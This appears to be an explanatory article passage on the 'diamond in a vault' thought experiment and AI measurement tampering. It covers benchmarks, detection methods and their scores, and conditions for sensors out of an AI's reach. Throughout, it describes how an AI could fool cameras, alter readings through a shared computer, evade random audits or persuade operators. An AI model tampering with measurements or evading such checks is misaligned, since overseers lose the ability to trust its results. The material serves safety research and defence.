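Christiano and colleagues found these failures by applying a strict standard, under which they reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore do not show that a real model would learn to simulate people. They chose this standard because a method that works only while AI cannot outsmart people might stop working with little warning. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues' theorem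 contributes to such an account.

### Adding more cameras

The owners could also install more cameras, including some that watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may fail against a sophisticated enough system, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

A larger search can cancel the benefit of extra cameras. Suppose the search examines 100 million plans that lose the diamond, and each camera would still show a diamond for a tenth of them. If the cameras fail independently, 100 of these plans would fool six cameras at once. A seventh camera cuts the number to ten, but a search ten times as large brings it back to 100.

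Whether the AI then picks a deceptive plan depends on how many honest plans score just as well. Suppose 100 deceptive plans get the top score. If 9,900 plans that really protect the diamond also get it, only 1% of the top-scoring plans are deceptive. If the thieves are so skilled that only 100 plans protect it, half are deceptive, and if no plan protects it, all are. Extra cameras are therefore less useful the harder a task is to do honestly, and people most want a powerful AI for very hard tasks.

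The cameras may not fail independently either. If they all send their pictures through one computer, a system that controls that computer can alter every picture, so six cameras are no better than one.

### The 2023 benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the thought experiment testable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They define measurement tampering as an AI manipulating several measurements to give the appearance of a good result without achieving it.

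Knowledge of sensor tampering might be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge because failed tampering can leave evidence. If a system takes over only one of two cameras, the pictures disagree, whereas if a plan fails without tampering, both cameras usually show the same bad result. A model that has learned to predict the measurements might therefore represent tampering differently from real success, even when the tampering works perfectly.

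Each of their four datasets consists of written descriptions or computer code, with several yes-or-no measurements for each example.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a simulated vault | The vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and a printed list of its contents | Four methods beat ordinary training |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The best method beat ordinary training but was far from perfect |
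| Edited texts | Whether the text contains positive emotion, predictions and a reference to a film | The best method beat ordinary training but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Computer programs | Whether the program passes each of its tests | No method clearly beat ordinary training |

The examples are divided into a trusted group and an untrusted group. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to understand, and all their measurements are correct. Some of the untrusted examples are "fake positives", where all the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and about 2,000 of the untrusted ones are fake positives. The detection method has to separate these from the "real positives", where the measurements look good because the outcome is good, without labels that identify the fake ones.

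Roger and colleagues' most successful method looked for evidence of tampering. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise examples in which the measurements disagreed. They hoped the probe would also respond to tampering that left no disagreement. A second method trained a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that the fakes among the untrusted successes would look stranger than the real ones. A third removed information about whether all the measurements looked good, then trained a probe on the trusted examples. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, omitted untrusted examples with all-good measurements from part of the training, so that the model would be less likely to associate signs of tampering with a good overall result.

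The score is the chance that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On the diamond data, the search for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the probe for strangeness 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that four methods come close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in another that none does.

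A score of 0.93 would still mean many false trips. If the scores of real and fake successes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real successes. That might be acceptable for choosing training examples, where developers can discard a good one with little harm, but not for deciding when to shut down a power plant.

A plausible explanation for the weak results on edited texts and programs is that measurements in those datasets often disagree for reasons other than tampering. A program with an ordinary mistake may pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. The datasets were also artificial, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. A commenter on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the Redwood researchers, objected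 that training a system against a detector rewards undetected tampering as well as not tampering. The researchers hoped that a detector that reads the model's internal activity would keep working as models improved, but the 2023 experiments did not test this.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Later work has produced better tools but no detector that works in every setting. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a question came with certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it came with others. They trained detectors on the models' internal activity on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions.

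The same detection method scored 0.94 on average with one model, Mistral 7B, and 0.79 with the other, Llama 3.1 8B. Outside arithmetic, every average score on Llama was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The method also needed unlabelled examples that included the faulty behaviour, so it suits faults that recur and would be less help against a disaster that happens once. Combining detectors may not help much, because tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the others. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be good enough when little is at stake.

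*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning several classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on some of the new, unlabelled examples. A person can then use a few correct labels for the new examples to find out which classifier is right. In the diamond example, this would mean training both reporters and opening the vault a few times when they disagree.

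Daniels and colleagues report that ACE is competitive on the 2023 tampering benchmark without using any of the untrusted measurements in training. That is a real advance, because an AI might have falsified those measurements. But ACE has to assume a minimum rate of disagreement between the classifiers. In tests on other datasets, a version that assumed at least 50% did poorly when the true rate was lower. Successful tampering might be very rare, so this assumption could matter a great deal. ACE also needs someone who can find out the truth in at least a few hard cases.

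*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it each time how good the evaluator is. Once the model is in use, the developers tell it that its evaluator is ideal, hoping it will continue the pattern and answer as a better-informed evaluator would want, which here means truthfully. Whether it does depends on how it generalises beyond its training, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that good behaviour in training cannot show how it will generalise.

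### When a sensor is out of reach

The simplest reply to the thought experiment is that somebody could walk into the vault and look. Many real sensors are beyond the control of the system they check. An agent that manages a shop's orders can change the shop's database, but not the bank's record of the payments.

A sensor is out of reach if the system can change the reading only by changing the thing measured. Write R for the reading, Y for the true outcome and A for the system's actions. The condition is

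P(R | Y, A) = P(R | Y)

This condition means that, once the outcome is fixed, the AI's actions make no difference to the sensor reading. If the diamond is gone, the chance that the sensor shows a diamond must be the same whatever the AI has done. The sensor may still make random errors, but the AI cannot cause them. Four precautions help meet this condition, and each has a limit.

The sensor should not share a computer, network or power supply with the system. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. "No wind" is still marked correct if the developers check the AI's answers against the same reports, but if they use a different station's reports, the AI scores higher by working out the wind from the first station's other measurements. A separate sensor makes errors easier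 to catch and also changes which answer earns the reward.

The system must be unable to change the reading at any point between the sensor and the person who acts on it, including in storage and in the software that displays it. Someone also has to test this, since the machines in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to be offline but were not. Even a protected sensor is little use if the system can persuade its operator to ignore the reading.

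*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) considers an intruder who can alter a limited number of the street sensors that count pedestrians. False counts that agree with one another can pass any test that looks only for statistical anomalies. The proposed defence therefore relies on a physical model of how crowds move, which the intruder cannot edit. Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if some of them, or the model that links them, are protected from tampering.

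A reading is harder for a system to influence if it is taken after the system has finished its work and lost its access, although a false reading that persists could survive the delay. Random timing helps catch false readings that don't persist. If a system can keep up a false reading for only one hour a day, it could fool an inspector who always comes at noon, but an inspection at a random time has a 23 in 24 chance of falling outside that hour.

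In a physical audit, people directly inspect what the sensors monitor in a random sample of cases. If they open the vault after 5% of tasks and the AI has tampered 60 times, the chance that they miss every instance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But any single instance has a 95% chance of escaping, so sampling is much better at catching repeated tampering than one catastrophic instance. The penalty must also be large. If a fake success earns one point when nobody inspects it and an honest failure earns nothing, the developers have to deduct more than 19 points for each fake they discover to make faking score worse on average than failing honestly.

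Audits also supply correct labels for cases where the camera was wrong, which the original training data lacked. They can do this only if the auditors can tell a real diamond from a good imitation.

These conditions hold for many tasks that AI systems do now, particularly when the outcome is concrete and appears quickly. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. People can measure in several ways whether the plant is generating electricity. But even a tamper-proof meter may measure the wrong thing, because the plant could meet a delivery target by buying electricity from someone else.

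Other tasks have no such sensor. A commenter on LessWrong's *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argued that people cannot build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important work they want advanced AI to do. It is hard to establish that this is true of most such work, but Roger and colleagues accept that the problem exists. Their example is research whose value experts can recognise only once it has succeeded. An AI could produce years of plausible but useless work without touching any instrument, and even the best-protected sensor would not detect it.

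Even a perfect sensor gives its reading too late to prevent an irreversible action. Roger and colleagues suggest having a model predict the measurements before the action, then checking the prediction for signs of tampering. This could stop a disaster in time, but the check would depend on what people can learn from inside a model, not on a measurement of the outcome. The two reporters pose the same problem.
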